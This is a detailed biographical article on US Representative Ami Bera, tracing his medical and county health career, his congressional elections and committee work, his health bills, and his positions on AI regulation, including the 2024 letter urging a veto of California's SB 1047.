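# Ami Bera: his medical career, his election to Congress and his positions on AI

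## Medical training, practice and teaching, 1987 to 2012

Ami Bera (born 2 March 1965 in Los Angeles) is an American physician and Democratic politician who has represented the Sacramento area of California in the US House of Representatives since January 2013. His entry in the Biographical Directory of the US Congress, reprinted in the congressional vote database Voteview on the page *BERA, Ami (1965-)*, lists his election to seven two-year terms, from the 113th Congress to the 119th, which ends in January 2027.

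### Training

Bera earned a bachelor's degree in biological sciences in 1987 and an MD in 1991, both from the University of California, Irvine. Both dates appear in the Biographical Directory and in *Ami Bera*, a 2018 chapter in the House's history volume Asian and Pacific Islander Americans in Congress. In 2013 his office wrote, in Congressman Ami Bera's *Full Biography*, that he paid for medical school with part-time work and federal student loans and left owing less than $10,000. A later version of that text, preserved in *Bera, Ami, 1965-*, an entry in the archival name index SNAC, adds scholarships and help from his family.

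He then did his residency, a doctor's supervised training in a specialty, at California Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. His specialty was internal medicine, the diagnosis and treatment of adult illness without surgery. *Amerish Bera, MD*, on the doctors' network Doximity, dates the residency 1991 to 1995, while *Ami Bera*, in LittleSis' database of influential people, gives 1994. Both can be right, because a residency in internal medicine takes three years and a chief resident, who schedules and teaches the junior residents, often stays for a fourth. Bera became chief resident, according to his office. California licensed him in 1993, during his residency, and he later became board certified in internal medicine.

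### MedClinic and Mercy Healthcare

He moved from San Francisco to Sacramento and joined MedClinic Medical Group. The published biographies don't give dates for the job. While in his later county post, Bera recalled practicing for about four years after the move, during which he also worked half time as an administrator for Mercy Healthcare, a hospital system. The county post began in 1999, so the move would have been in about 1995, the year his residency ended according to Doximity.

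His office credits him with several leadership roles at MedClinic and with improving the practice's clinical efficiency. The biography has no figures and does not specify whether this meant shorter waits, fewer needless tests or more patients per doctor. The efficiency claim rests on his office's word, as no outside evidence on the group's performance in those years has turned up.

From 1997 to 1999, Bera was medical director of care management at Mercy, which ran seven hospitals in the area. The dates come from *On The Ballot*, a page by Vote Smart, a non-profit that compiles candidates' biographies. The job was part-time, according to the House history volume, and covered only care management, which means coordinating treatment for patients, especially the chronically ill, so that they get the right care in the right place and stay in hospital no longer than necessary.

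The local market gave doctors and hospitals reasons to take an interest in care management. *Sacramento* (2009), a regional study by the California HealthCare Foundation, a health philanthropy, traced how mergers, mainly in the 1990s, had turned 15 independent hospitals into four large systems, including Mercy. It also found an entrenched form of prepaid care in which a medical group received a fixed monthly sum per patient for an agreed set of services and bore the loss if the care cost more. Hospitals mostly received daily rates instead. Bera's office states that he designed and implemented a care management strategy for all seven Mercy hospitals. No outside source records whether stays grew shorter or costs fell as a result.

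If these dates are right, Bera practised medicine full time for at most about two years after his residency, because from 1997 on at least half of his work was administrative.

### Sacramento County

The dated records agree that Bera was chief medical officer of Sacramento County from 1999 to 2004. He was also called medical director of the county's primary health care system, which describes the work better. He had to find ways to treat people who could not pay, which meant dealing with county, state and federal funders, the four hospital systems, employers and insurers.

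California law makes counties responsible for the medical care of poor residents who have no other support. Some counties run a public hospital to meet this duty. Sacramento County had none, so it provided primary, dental and mental health care at its own clinics and paid the University of California, Davis, for most specialist, emergency and hospital treatment, under a contract that the county ended in 2008. The people entitled to this care were the "medically indigent", typically childless adults with incomes below twice the federal poverty level who did not qualify for Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes. The California HealthCare Foundation counted about 50,000 of them in 2009. The county had little role in the care of Medi-Cal patients, because the state paid private health plans directly to cover most of them. Other uninsured people relied mainly on private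 charitable clinics.

The uninsured as a whole were a much larger group, more than 200,000 county residents according to a figure published in 2002, and Bera's responsibilities included finding care for them. That figure looks high, because the Foundation's 2007 figures (8.6 percent uninsured in a four-county region of 2.1 million people) come to about 180,000 for the whole region, of which Sacramento County is only a part. The two numbers may not contradict each other, since they are five years apart and a count of people uninsured at any time in a year will always exceed a count on a single day. His office's more modest statement that he delivered care to tens of thousands of residents fits the 50,000 who were entitled to the county's own services.

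Nothing suggests that Bera was also the county's public health officer, and none of the biographical records gives him that title. Every California county must appoint a physician to that separate post, which looks after the health of the whole population and includes tracking infectious disease and the power to order quarantine. Bera's job concerned patients and the clinics that treated them. Sacramento County Department of Health Services' *Who We Are* still lists medical, pharmacy and correctional care under a separate division, Primary Health Services, and shows that the county health centre has its own chief medical officer. The present arrangement is only weak evidence that the two jobs were separate in 2002.

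SacAdvantage, a programme from Bera's time at the county, opened in the autumn of 2002 and subsidised health insurance for low-paid workers in small firms. His immediate aim that season was to make it succeed. California Healthline, a daily digest of health policy news, reported the rules in *Sacramento County To Launch Program To Help Small Business Employees Purchase Health*. A firm had to have between two and 50 employees and to have offered no coverage for at least a year. A worker had to earn less than three times the federal poverty level, then about $53,000 for a family of four, and not qualify for other coverage. The programme paid 40 to 65 percent of the premium for the cheapest plan, depending on income. The employer paid at least half of the remainder and the worker paid the rest. On a premium of $200 a month with the highest subsidy, the programme would have paid $130, the employer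 at least $35 and the worker at most $35.

The tobacco companies' settlement with the states provided $2 million for a two-year pilot, according to California Healthline's *Funding Questions Loom for Sacramento County Insurance Pool*, and a federal grant added $695,000 in 2003. An industry group, the Healthcare Leadership Council, gave the programme an award at its launch, before it had any results.

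The programme's results were small. The county had capped enrolment at 500 employees and their dependants. In August 2006, about two years after Bera left, the programme covered 313 employees at fewer than 50 companies, according to California Healthline's *Sacramento Officials Work To Maintain Purchasing Pool*. That was equivalent to fewer than two in every thousand of the 200,000 uninsured people, though the count leaves out dependants. The number of employers more than doubled over the next two years, but the fund was running out of money, and the subsidies stopped on 30 November 2008. According to California Healthline's *Sacramento County Ends Subsidy Program for Health Care Benefits*, 24 employers dropped their health benefits, 54 moved to plans without a subsidy and 78 had not decided.

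Those 54 firms are the best sign of a lasting effect, because only firms that had been offering no insurance could join. But none of these reports mentions Bera, and he was gone for most of the time the programme ran. A subsidy also moves part of a premium from one payer to another without making treatment cheaper. His office says that as chief medical officer he fought to reduce the cost of health care and create jobs, but no outside evidence has come to light that he achieved either.

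### UC Davis

Bera left the county in 2004 to become an associate dean at a medical school. Official records differ on which school it was and when he left the job.

| Record | School | Post | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical Directory, as reprinted by Voteview | UC Irvine | Associate dean | 2004–2007 |
| House history volume, Asian and Pacific Islander Americans in Congress | UC Davis | Associate dean | 2004–2008 |
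| 2013 biography by the office of Congressman Ami Bera | UC Davis | Associate dean for admissions and outreach | Not given |
| Vote Smart | UC Davis | Associate dean, admissions | 2004–2007 |

UC Davis is almost certainly right. In December 2009, three years before he won a seat and acquired an official biography, the Indian news site Rediff (2009) reported that he had recently been associate dean for admissions there. Bera cited the job himself in a 2013 interview, Comstock's *Paging Dr. Bera*, when he was talking about the shortage of rural doctors. (The magazine's introduction has the wrong year for his election to Congress, so his own words are worth more here than its summary of his career.)

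An applicant who reviewed a UC Davis interview day on Student Doctor Network, a site for people applying to medical school, remembered a thoughtful Dr Bera giving honest talks about life as a student and afterwards. The review is anonymous and undated, but its writer had no stake in a politician's biography. Distance also favors Davis over Irvine. Bera had lived in Elk Grove, just south of Sacramento, since about 1997, and Irvine is some 400 miles away.

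A single sentence in the Biographical Directory contradicts this, placing the deanship at UC Irvine. LittleSis, SNAC and Voteview hold copies of his entry from his third, fifth and seventh terms respectively. Each copy lists more Congresses than the last, and the latest adds his high school, but the sentence about the deanship is the same in all three. Because the copies repeat one statement, they do not corroborate each other. A compiler who had just entered UC Irvine for both degrees may have repeated it in the next line by mistake, but this is a guess.

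The end date of Bera's deanship is harder to establish. Edwin Garcia, writing for UC Davis in 2024, says Mark Henderson was promoted to associate dean for admissions in 2007, which fits the years in the Biographical Directory and on Vote Smart. The House volume's date of 2008 could still be right if Bera kept a dean's title for other work, such as outreach, after Henderson took over admissions. A copy of Bera's federal provider record, NewBizBot's *DR. Amerish Babulal Bera, MD*, lists a practice address at UC Davis Medical Center and was last updated in January 2008, but a doctor can practise at a hospital without being a dean. The best-supported account is that Bera was a dean at UC Davis from 2004 to 2007, so the Biographical Directory seems to have the right years but the wrong campus.

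An associate dean for admissions and outreach oversees how the school recruits applicants and selects students. Garcia, describing Henderson's work, reports that a faculty committee had to assess more than 5,000 applications a year. Garcia also reports that when Henderson took over, African American, Latino and Native American students made up only 10 percent of the newest class, in a state where minorities together were already the majority. This is the only outside figure relevant to Bera's time in the post, but Garcia does not mention Bera, and without a comparable figure for 2004 it is impossible to tell whether the share rose or fell under him. The online admissions system and the more diverse classes for which the school later became known date from Henderson's tenure.

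His office also says he helped the university's student-run clinics find new ways to reach people who needed care. These clinics treat underserved patients for free, and there are seven of them, according to UC Davis School of Medicine's *Admissions Overview*. No outside account describes what Bera did for them.

He was also a clinical professor of medicine. Clinical professors are doctors who teach students and residents mainly through work with patients, and many do not run a research laboratory. He clearly taught at UC Davis, as the House volume, his office and his campaign's *About Dr. Ami Bera* on Bera for Congress all record. The usual dates, 2005 to 2012, are less certain. Vote Smart lists the post as "2005-present", apparently not updated after he entered Congress. The full range appears without a source in an encyclopaedia text that SNAC reproduces. The starting year therefore rests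 on one undocumented listing, and 2012 may be only an inference from the month he took his seat.

His campaign says he served as a doctor for 21 years, which suggests that his medical career ran from his MD in 1991 to 2012. The House volume's figure of more than 25 years as a physician by 2018 is possible only if it includes his first years in Congress.

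## Elections, committee posts and health bills

### The two contests with Dan Lungren

Bera was still teaching at UC Davis when he first ran for Congress in 2010. His opponent in California's 3rd district was Dan Lungren, a Republican who had won the seat three times. No other Democrat sought the nomination. Bera raised more money than Lungren over the five quarters to mid-2010, and he was the only Democratic challenger in the country with more cash than a Republican incumbent. His father later admitted breaking the law to provide some of the money.

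The Democrats' House campaign committee listed the seat among 17 it hoped to win. For a while the ratings service CQ Politics called the race a toss-up, the only race with a Republican incumbent to get that rating. But Republicans did very well nationally that year. Lungren led 46 percent to 38 in a September poll by the website Daily Kos, and in November Bera lost with 113,128 votes, or 43.2 percent. Lungren took about half of the vote, and minor candidates shared the rest.

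Two years later Bera beat Lungren with 51.7 percent of the vote. California redraws its congressional map after each census, and in 2011 a citizens' commission drew it for the first time. Lungren's seat became the 7th district and lost all its territory outside Sacramento County, where Bera had been chief medical officer. This made the district slightly friendlier to Democrats.

The election rules had also changed since 2010, when each party chose its candidate in its own primary and the winners met in November. In 2012 California held its first regular congressional elections under the top-two primary, in which all candidates appear on one June ballot and any voter can choose any of them. The two with the most votes go on to November, even if they belong to the same party, so minor-party candidates rarely reach the November ballot.

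This makes Bera's improvement look larger than it was. In 2010 he won about 46 percent of the votes cast for the two main candidates, so his real gain was between five and six points rather than eight and a half.

Bera came second in the June primary with 41.0 percent, some 12 or 13 points behind Lungren. He would also have advanced to November under the old rules, as the Democratic nominee, but the new system produced a head-to-head result five months early. That result was a poor forecast of the general election, which Bera won. About 120,000 people voted in the primary and about 273,000 in November, when the presidency was also on the ballot. Bera's total rose by some 92,000, about 60 percent of the increase. The new boundaries and the presidential turnout came in the same year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to his win.

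The count was slow, and on 13 November, a week after the election, Bera went to the orientation for new members without knowing whether he had won. Lungren chaired the House committee that ran the event. The Associated Press called the race for Bera two days later, and he won by about 9,200 votes.

### Results from 2014 to 2024

| Year | District | Republican opponent | Bera's votes | Bera's share |
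|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3rd | Dan Lungren | 113,128 | 43.2% (lost) |
| 2012 | 7th | Dan Lungren | 141,241 | 51.7% |
| 2014 | 7th | Doug Ose | 92,521 | 50.4% |
| 2016 | 7th | Scott Jones | 152,133 | 51.2% |
| 2018 | 7th | Andrew Grant | 155,016 | 55.0% |
| 2020 | 7th | Buzz Patterson | 217,416 | 56.6% |
| 2022 | 6th | Tamika Hamilton | 121,058 | 56.0% |
| 2024 | 6th | Christine Bish | 165,408 | 57.6% |

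Bera's closest race was in 2014. His opponent, Doug Ose, had represented an earlier version of the district from 1999 to 2005, and both parties saw Bera as one of the most vulnerable Democrats in the House. The Democratic campaign committee planned to spend $1.7 million on advertising for him. He was more than 3,000 votes behind on election night but won by fewer than 1,500 after officials counted the remaining postal ballots.

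In 2016 he had trouble with his own party first. His home Democratic club in Elk Grove voted in January not to endorse him, citing his record on trade and on Syrian refugees. Bera had supported the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement among Pacific countries. He had also voted in November 2015 for a bill that would in effect have halted the resettlement of refugees from Syria and Iraq. The state party convention endorsed him in February all the same, with 90 percent of the delegates in favor. In November he beat Scott Jones, the county sheriff, by about 7,000 votes. (A smaller margin of 4,802 also circulates, but it comes from a count in mid-November, before the final totals.)

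He has won by much wider margins since then, about 10 points in 2018 and more in each of the next three elections. The commission's next map, first used in 2022, moved him to the 6th district, which is also in Sacramento County.

### His father's conviction

In May 2016, six months before Bera faced Jones in the election, his father, Babulal Bera, pleaded guilty to two felony counts of election fraud. Federal law limits how much one person may give to a candidate and forbids giving in someone else's name. Babulal Bera got around the limit by having other people contribute to his son's 2010 and 2012 campaigns and then paying them back. In August a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in federal prison and fined him $100,200.

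Prosecutors said they had found no indication that Bera or his campaign staff knew about the scheme or took part in it, and they did not charge him. Their statement does not prove that he did not know, but nothing on record contradicts it.

A separate exchange of donations had drawn attention two years earlier. The parents of Kevin Strouse, a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania, gave money to Bera's campaign, and Bera's parents gave a similar amount to Strouse's. Campaign finance experts told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that the donations appeared legal, but two of them said an agreement between the families to trade contributions could look like an attempt to evade the limits. The exchange was not part of the later conviction.

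### The 2026 election

California's districts changed again mid-decade, before the 2026 election. In November 2025 voters approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's map with one designed to win the Democrats up to five more seats. It was a response to Republican redistricting in other states, above all Texas. Bera moved from the 6th district to the redrawn 3rd, which has different boundaries from the 3rd district where he lost in 2010.

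Quasim (2026), in *Ami Bera wins eighth term in Congress, extends record*, describes the new district as El Dorado and Nevada counties with parts of Placer and Sacramento counties. The move took Bera well beyond Sacramento County for the first time since he entered Congress. The new seat is also slightly less safe. The Cook Partisan Voting Index, which compares a district's presidential vote with the country's, rates it six points more Democratic than the nation and his old seat eight points.

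Bera was initially expected to face Kevin Kiley, who had been elected as a Republican in the 3rd district under the old lines. Kiley instead ran as an independent in the redrawn 6th and lost to Richard Pan, another Democratic physician. Bera came first in the June primary with 34.3 percent and faced Robb Tucker, a Republican member of the Nevada County Board of Supervisors, in November.

Bera won comfortably. The latest districtwide count, as of 7 November, gave him 120,081 votes (57.96 percent) and Tucker 87,087 (42.04 percent), according to *Most AAPI Incumbents Do Well in California Congressional Races* (2026), a report in Rafu Shimpo, a Japanese American newspaper in Los Angeles. Quasim had put Bera at 59.7 percent three days earlier, so later ballots narrowed his lead, whereas they had helped him in 2014.

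According to Quasim, Bera had 62 percent of the early count in Sacramento County, 59 percent in Nevada County and 58 percent in El Dorado County, while Tucker led in Placer County with 56 percent. Tucker was losing in the county he helps to govern, though officials there had counted only about half of the ballots.

These figures are not final, but a lead of almost 33,000 votes leaves no real doubt about the winner. The secretary of state has until 11 December to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026), and no certified vote share was available in early December.

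Bera will begin representing the 3rd district in January 2027, when the new Congress meets. Until then he still represents the 6th. His press release *Rep. Bera Signs Discharge Petition to Force Vote* (2026), issued two weeks after the election, lists the 6th as his district.

### Committee posts

The House does most of its detailed work on legislation in committees. Each bill goes to the committee or committees responsible for its subject, and most bills never get past that stage. A member's committee seats therefore largely determine which bills he can shape before the whole House votes.

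Bera joined the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee when he entered Congress in 2013, and he still sits on Foreign Affairs. The Science Committee oversees civilian research and the agencies that fund or conduct it, including NASA and the National Science Foundation. He later became its vice chair. The vice chair comes from the majority party, so he can only have held that post between January 2019 and January 2023, when Democrats controlled the House.

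Bera had left the Science Committee by the 119th Congress. The House Clerk's *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States*, dated 16 September 2025, lists him only on Foreign Affairs and the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. He probably left Science in early 2023, at the start of the 118th Congress, but the list covers only the 119th, so it doesn't show when he left.

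*Committees and Caucuses*, a page on U.S. Representative Ami Bera's official website, lists his current duties. He serves on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles legislation and oversight on foreign policy, diplomacy and foreign aid. He is the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on its subcommittee for East Asia and the Pacific, and he also sits on its subcommittee for South and Central Asia. A ranking member leads the minority's side in hearings, but the chair decides what the subcommittee takes up.

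The Intelligence Committee oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the military's intelligence programmes. Bera serves on two of its subcommittees, one for the NSA and cyber matters and the other for what the House calls the national intelligence enterprise. Much of the committee's work is secret, so the public record shows little of what any one member does there.

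Bera's work on Foreign Affairs has included relations with India. *Ami Bera, longest-serving Indian American in Congress, wins eighth term* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes a five-member delegation that he led to India in September 2025. The Trump administration had just announced a $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers. Bera criticized the policy as poorly thought through and predicted that technology companies would expand in India instead of hiring Americans. He repeated the objection at a congressional hearing that December. He also opposed the 50 percent tariff on Indian goods and urged President Trump to call Prime Minister Modi.

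On national security, he votes somewhat to the right of many House Democrats. He backed the final defence authorisation bill for 2026 and opposed a June 2026 war-powers resolution on Lebanon, though he voted for resolutions to limit the president's war powers over Iran. IANS reports that DW-NOMINATE, a scale that places members from left to right according to their votes, ranks him 190th from the left among just over 210 House Democrats. The agency also calculated that he voted with most Democrats about 97 percent of the time between January 2025 and mid-September 2026. Both can be true because most House votes divide the parties, while a member's rank within the party depends on the smaller number that divide Democrats.

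### Health bills

Neither of Bera's current committees handles health care. In the House, bills on public health mostly go to Energy and Commerce, and bills on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, go there or to Ways and Means. Bera could introduce a health bill, but members of other committees would decide whether it advanced. Two other Democratic physicians, Maxine Dexter and Herb Conaway, also lack seats on the two main health committees, according to the Clerk's roster, which lists both on Veterans' Affairs.

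The bill most closely tied to Bera's own experience came after a rabid fox attacked nine people around the Capitol on 4 April 2022. The fox bit Bera, who then had the course of injections that prevents rabies. The disease is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so a patient cannot safely wait to see whether treatment is necessary. The full course can cost more than $5,000 and combines a vaccine with rabies immunoglobulin, ready-made antibodies that protect the patient until the vaccine takes effect.

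That September, to coincide with World Rabies Day, Bera introduced the Affordable Rabies Treatment for Uninsured Act. It would have created a government programme to reimburse doctors and hospitals for giving the injections to uninsured people. In his county work, Bera had also had to find funding for patients who could not pay. The bill did not become law. Bills lapse at the end of the Congress in which they are introduced, and that Congress had about three months left.

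He also sponsored the DROP Act, which dealt with the disposal of unused drugs. Internists often worry about leftover medicines, especially opioid painkillers, because relatives or visitors can take them. That bill does not appear to have become law either.

Bera also works on health issues as co-chair of the Democratic Doctors Caucus and the Childhood Cancer Caucus. Caucuses are voluntary groups of members with a shared interest, and they have no formal power over bills. The Doctors Caucus will have more potential members from January. IANS (2026), citing a count by the American College of Gastroenterology, reports that the next House will have nine Democratic physicians, three of them new. Bera and Raul Ruiz, also of California, have served the longest of the nine, both since 2013.

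### Sponsorship and enacted laws

Each House bill has one sponsor, the member who introduces it. Other members can cosponsor the bill to show support, whether or not they work on it. Bera sponsored the rabies bill. He was also the 25th of 62 cosponsors of a bipartisan bill on stillbirth, which became law in July 2024 and made clear that states may spend certain federal health funds on preventing stillbirths. His support probably did not determine whether it passed.

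Bera cosponsored 95 measures that became law in his first five terms, according to a tally from Library of Congress records, but such totals can mean little. Of these, 44 named a federal property such as a post office, and another 37 had at least a third of the House as cosponsors. Only one had fewer than 30 cosponsors. It extended a programme against nutria, large invasive rodents whose burrows can weaken the levees of the delta south of Sacramento, and made California eligible for its grants. Bera was the last of its seven cosponsors. In his sixth term he cosponsored 15 measures that became law, including 11 naming bills.

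Counting only the laws that a member sponsored would remove most of this padding, but it would still be a weak measure of influence. It would give a law that renames a post office the same weight as one that rewrites a health programme. Leaders also often fold the text of one member's bill into a much larger one, and the official count then credits the sponsor of the larger bill. The majority party controls which bills reach the floor, and Democrats will have been in the minority for ten of Bera's first 14 years in the House.

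Counting the laws a member has sponsored leaves out much of their work, such as questioning officials, amending other people's bills and pressing their leaders for votes. U.S. Representative Ami Bera announced on 18 November 2026 that he had signed a discharge petition the day before on a bill to give Afghans in the United States temporary protection from deportation. A discharge petition forces a vote on a bill that the majority's leaders have not brought to the floor if 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign it. If the petition succeeds and the bill passes, the official record will still list the law under its sponsor's name.

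## Positions on artificial intelligence

Bera is best known on AI for joining seven other House Democrats from California in August 2024 to ask Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large AI models. He also served on the House AI Task Force that year, and in 2025 he signed a letter defending state AI laws. His interviews and panel remarks, most of them about medicine, are better evidence of how he thinks than the joint letters, which he agreed with but may not have written.

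### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all developers. Wiener (2024) described its main requirements in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Developers had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down a power grid, and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. They also had to be able to switch the model off while it was in their possession.

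According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, the bill would also have required developers to publish how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down, and made them liable for catastrophes. It would have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

The bill changed on the day of the veto letter. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, describes amendments that Wiener accepted from the AI company Anthropic. The amendments dropped a planned state agency and gave its work to an existing one. They also removed the risk of perjury charges over safety certificates and let the attorney general sue only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent.

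### The veto letter of 15 August 2024

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, then the ranking member of the House Science Committee, led the letter, which Bera, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa also signed. The signers acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill.

Lofgren or the committee's staff probably drafted it. Eight days earlier she had written to Wiener alone, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. The two texts share arguments and phrases, including the claims that the science of AI safety is in its "infancy" and that the bill creates "unnecessary risks" for California's economy. Nothing suggests that Bera contributed any wording.

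The signers argued that the bill was premature because nobody yet had the reliable methods it depended on for measuring and reducing the risks in question. Lofgren had pointed out in an earlier letter, for example, that the bill tied liability to guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not yet exist.

Wiener had already answered Lofgren on this point. He wrote that NIST had published a detailed draft and that the largest developers had promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to run such tests. He added that waiting for fully settled standards would mean never legislating. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to Bera and the other signers by name on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. According to Gandhi, the bill required only "reasonable care" and did not make NIST's guidance binding.

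Both sides accepted that the science was young, but they disagreed about whether developers should have legal duties before it matured. The immature science would have left developers unsure what a court would accept. This was not a decisive objection to such duties, because courts often judge whether people took reasonable care without a technical standard.

The signers called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored harms already visible, such as disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. To stop people from building weapons with AI's help, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools involved, as Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) recalled in a follow-up letter on 19 August.

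Wiener answered that California usually handles one problem per bill, and he listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects from election deepfakes to automated discrimination. Gandhi likewise called the choice between present and future harms a false one. Their argument was stronger on this point. Newsom later signed 17 other AI-related bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call, and some of them covered deepfakes.

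The signers' objection to the evidence was stronger. Lofgren had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Wiener cited biosecurity experts who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon, which was a forecast, though a serious one. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) expressed the same concern about the next generation of models and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

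The signers warned that the law could harm California's economy because companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. They also feared that if the law held developers responsible for what others did with their models, developers might stop sharing open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. Small firms that build on those models would then suffer.

Supporters replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a company. Wiener also recalled similar warnings about the state's privacy law, which had not driven technology firms away. The duty to switch off an open-source model ended once the model left the developer's possession. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model took over responsibility for its safety.

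These replies address relocation better than they address withheld models. Lofgren had pointed out that Meta kept some advanced models out of Europe because of European rules, although it continued to do business there. The original developer could also still be responsible for a modified model if the modification cost less than $10 million. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that a developer who had tested a model properly might be held responsible for someone else's changes.

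The legislature passed the bill easily, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the cost threshold, arguing that the bill covered even basic uses of a large model and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. His objections overlap only partly with those in the letter. Google, Mozilla and others had also lobbied against the bill, so nobody can say how much the eight members affected the outcome.

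Bera did not oppose everything in SB 1047. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the signers of the August letter to lead on national AI policy. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, quotes the group's reminder that the signers had supported whistleblower protections in that letter. In a second letter, on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo said the amended bill was better but still unacceptable. Bera did not sign the second letter, and no record shows whether the amendments changed his mind.

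### The House AI Task Force

Bera had been on the House AI Task Force for about six months when he signed the veto letter. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the task force in February 2024 and each appointed 12 members. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Jeffries's office, lists Bera among the Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired the group, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair.

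The Task Force met 25 times and released its report on 17 December 2024. The report contained more than 60 findings and more than 80 recommendations but had no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *House Task Force on AI Issues Report and Proposes Healthcare Recommendations* (2025) describes it as a blueprint for later oversight and legislation, including on AI in health care.

Its central recommendation was to regulate AI by sector. The agency that already oversees a field would also oversee AI in it, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle AI in medical devices. Obernolte's reason was that the same technology can be dangerous in a medical device and harmless in a video game. SB 1047 instead singled out models by their training cost, whatever their use.

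The report and the veto letter are compatible, but backing the report did not commit a member to signing the letter. Of the four California Democrats on the Task Force, Bera and Eshoo signed it, while Lieu and Sara Jacobs did not.

No public account links Bera to a particular part of the report. He most likely focused on medicine, since he said at the time that he could make his "biggest contribution" in health care.

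### His own remarks on AI in medicine

In a 2024 FedScoop interview, *With worries about 'epidemic of loneliness,' Rep. Ami Bera shares hope*, Bera said he expected AI to help doctors diagnose illnesses faster and to take over some of their paperwork, leaving them more time for patients. He was not very worried about job losses because health care already had too few workers, and he predicted that patients would still want a person to explain what the computer had found.

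He was more worried about loneliness, especially among young men. He said people could already form relationships with artificial companions and asked whether this would deepen their isolation. He was less definite about regulation, but he wanted to invite technology companies and doctors' groups to explain how they saw AI and what Congress should be asking, and he called for a public-private partnership.

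By February 2025, Bera was arguing more clearly for a regulatory framework "at the federal level as opposed to 50 different states". At an event with Obernolte, recorded in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, he called for rules that protect people without stifling innovation. He also warned against panic over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, saying that American and European companies still had a large advantage, though China was improving and export controls needed careful design.

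Bera said some algorithms that hospitals build and test on their own patients were already saving lives. But he asked whether one that worked in San Francisco would work the same way in a small rural hospital in Alabama.

An example with invented numbers shows why it might not. Suppose an algorithm flags 80 percent of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90 percent of those who don't have it (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients, and the condition is more common at one of them.

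| | 20% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 40 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 30% |

Both hospitals use the same algorithm, but most of its alerts at the second are wrong. Doctors there may order needless tests or start ignoring the alerts. In practice, the sensitivity and specificity could change too, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. A test at one hospital can't show whether the tool is good enough for another.

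Bera said that an algorithm a regulator approves today could be "totally different a year from now", so he asked whether companies should be left to evaluate themselves. He also doubted that hospitals would keep sharing what they learned as openly, since a good algorithm would eventually give its owner a competitive advantage.

Bera discussed these questions again at a Washington Post Live event, almost certainly on 9 September 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *US Rep. Ami Bera looks to home state of California* places his appearance on a Tuesday morning shortly before a 30 September funding deadline. *How AI could transform the future of medicine*, a notice from the engineers' association IEEE, advertises a Washington Post Live discussion of AI and medicine on Tuesday 9 September. The notice does not name Bera, but the day and subject match.

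Bera said that the FDA "probably has most of the tools and authorities that it needs" to approve medical algorithms. The agency had by then approved nearly a thousand devices that use AI, but it has no authority over administrative software such as AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes. Bera did not ask for the FDA to have wider powers, but he admitted that it could not keep pace with generative AI even in products it regulates.

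Bera wanted algorithms to be monitored after approval without requiring the FDA to approve each one repeatedly or leaving companies to police themselves. He called the matter urgent but did not say who should do the monitoring or pay for it. That is the main gap in his position, because the San Francisco and Alabama problem can be detected only by checking the results at each hospital.

Bera was more definite about liability. He said doctors should remain responsible for the advice they give patients, even when an AI tool prompts a mistake. He also saw a risk that patients might sue doctors for not using a tool that would have caught an error. He expected the courts to work out both questions case by case.

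Bera also largely agreed with the Trump administration's plans to use AI in prior authorisation, the process by which an insurer approves treatment in advance. California bars insurers from using AI to deny care. Bera's position is compatible with that ban if AI only speeds up approvals, but the report of the event does not show whether he made that distinction.

Bera wanted a select subcommittee on AI that would hear experts in public. The Task Force's members had learned a great deal in briefings, and he thought voters should be able to see the experts and the questions. If House leaders refused, he would press for another task force.

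### State laws and federal rules

At the same event, Bera said he was glad that a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws had failed. The Senate rejected the moratorium, which was proposed in the 2025 budget bill, by 99 votes to 1. Bera suggested that Congress work with states such as California and Colorado on a framework that it could later adopt nationally.

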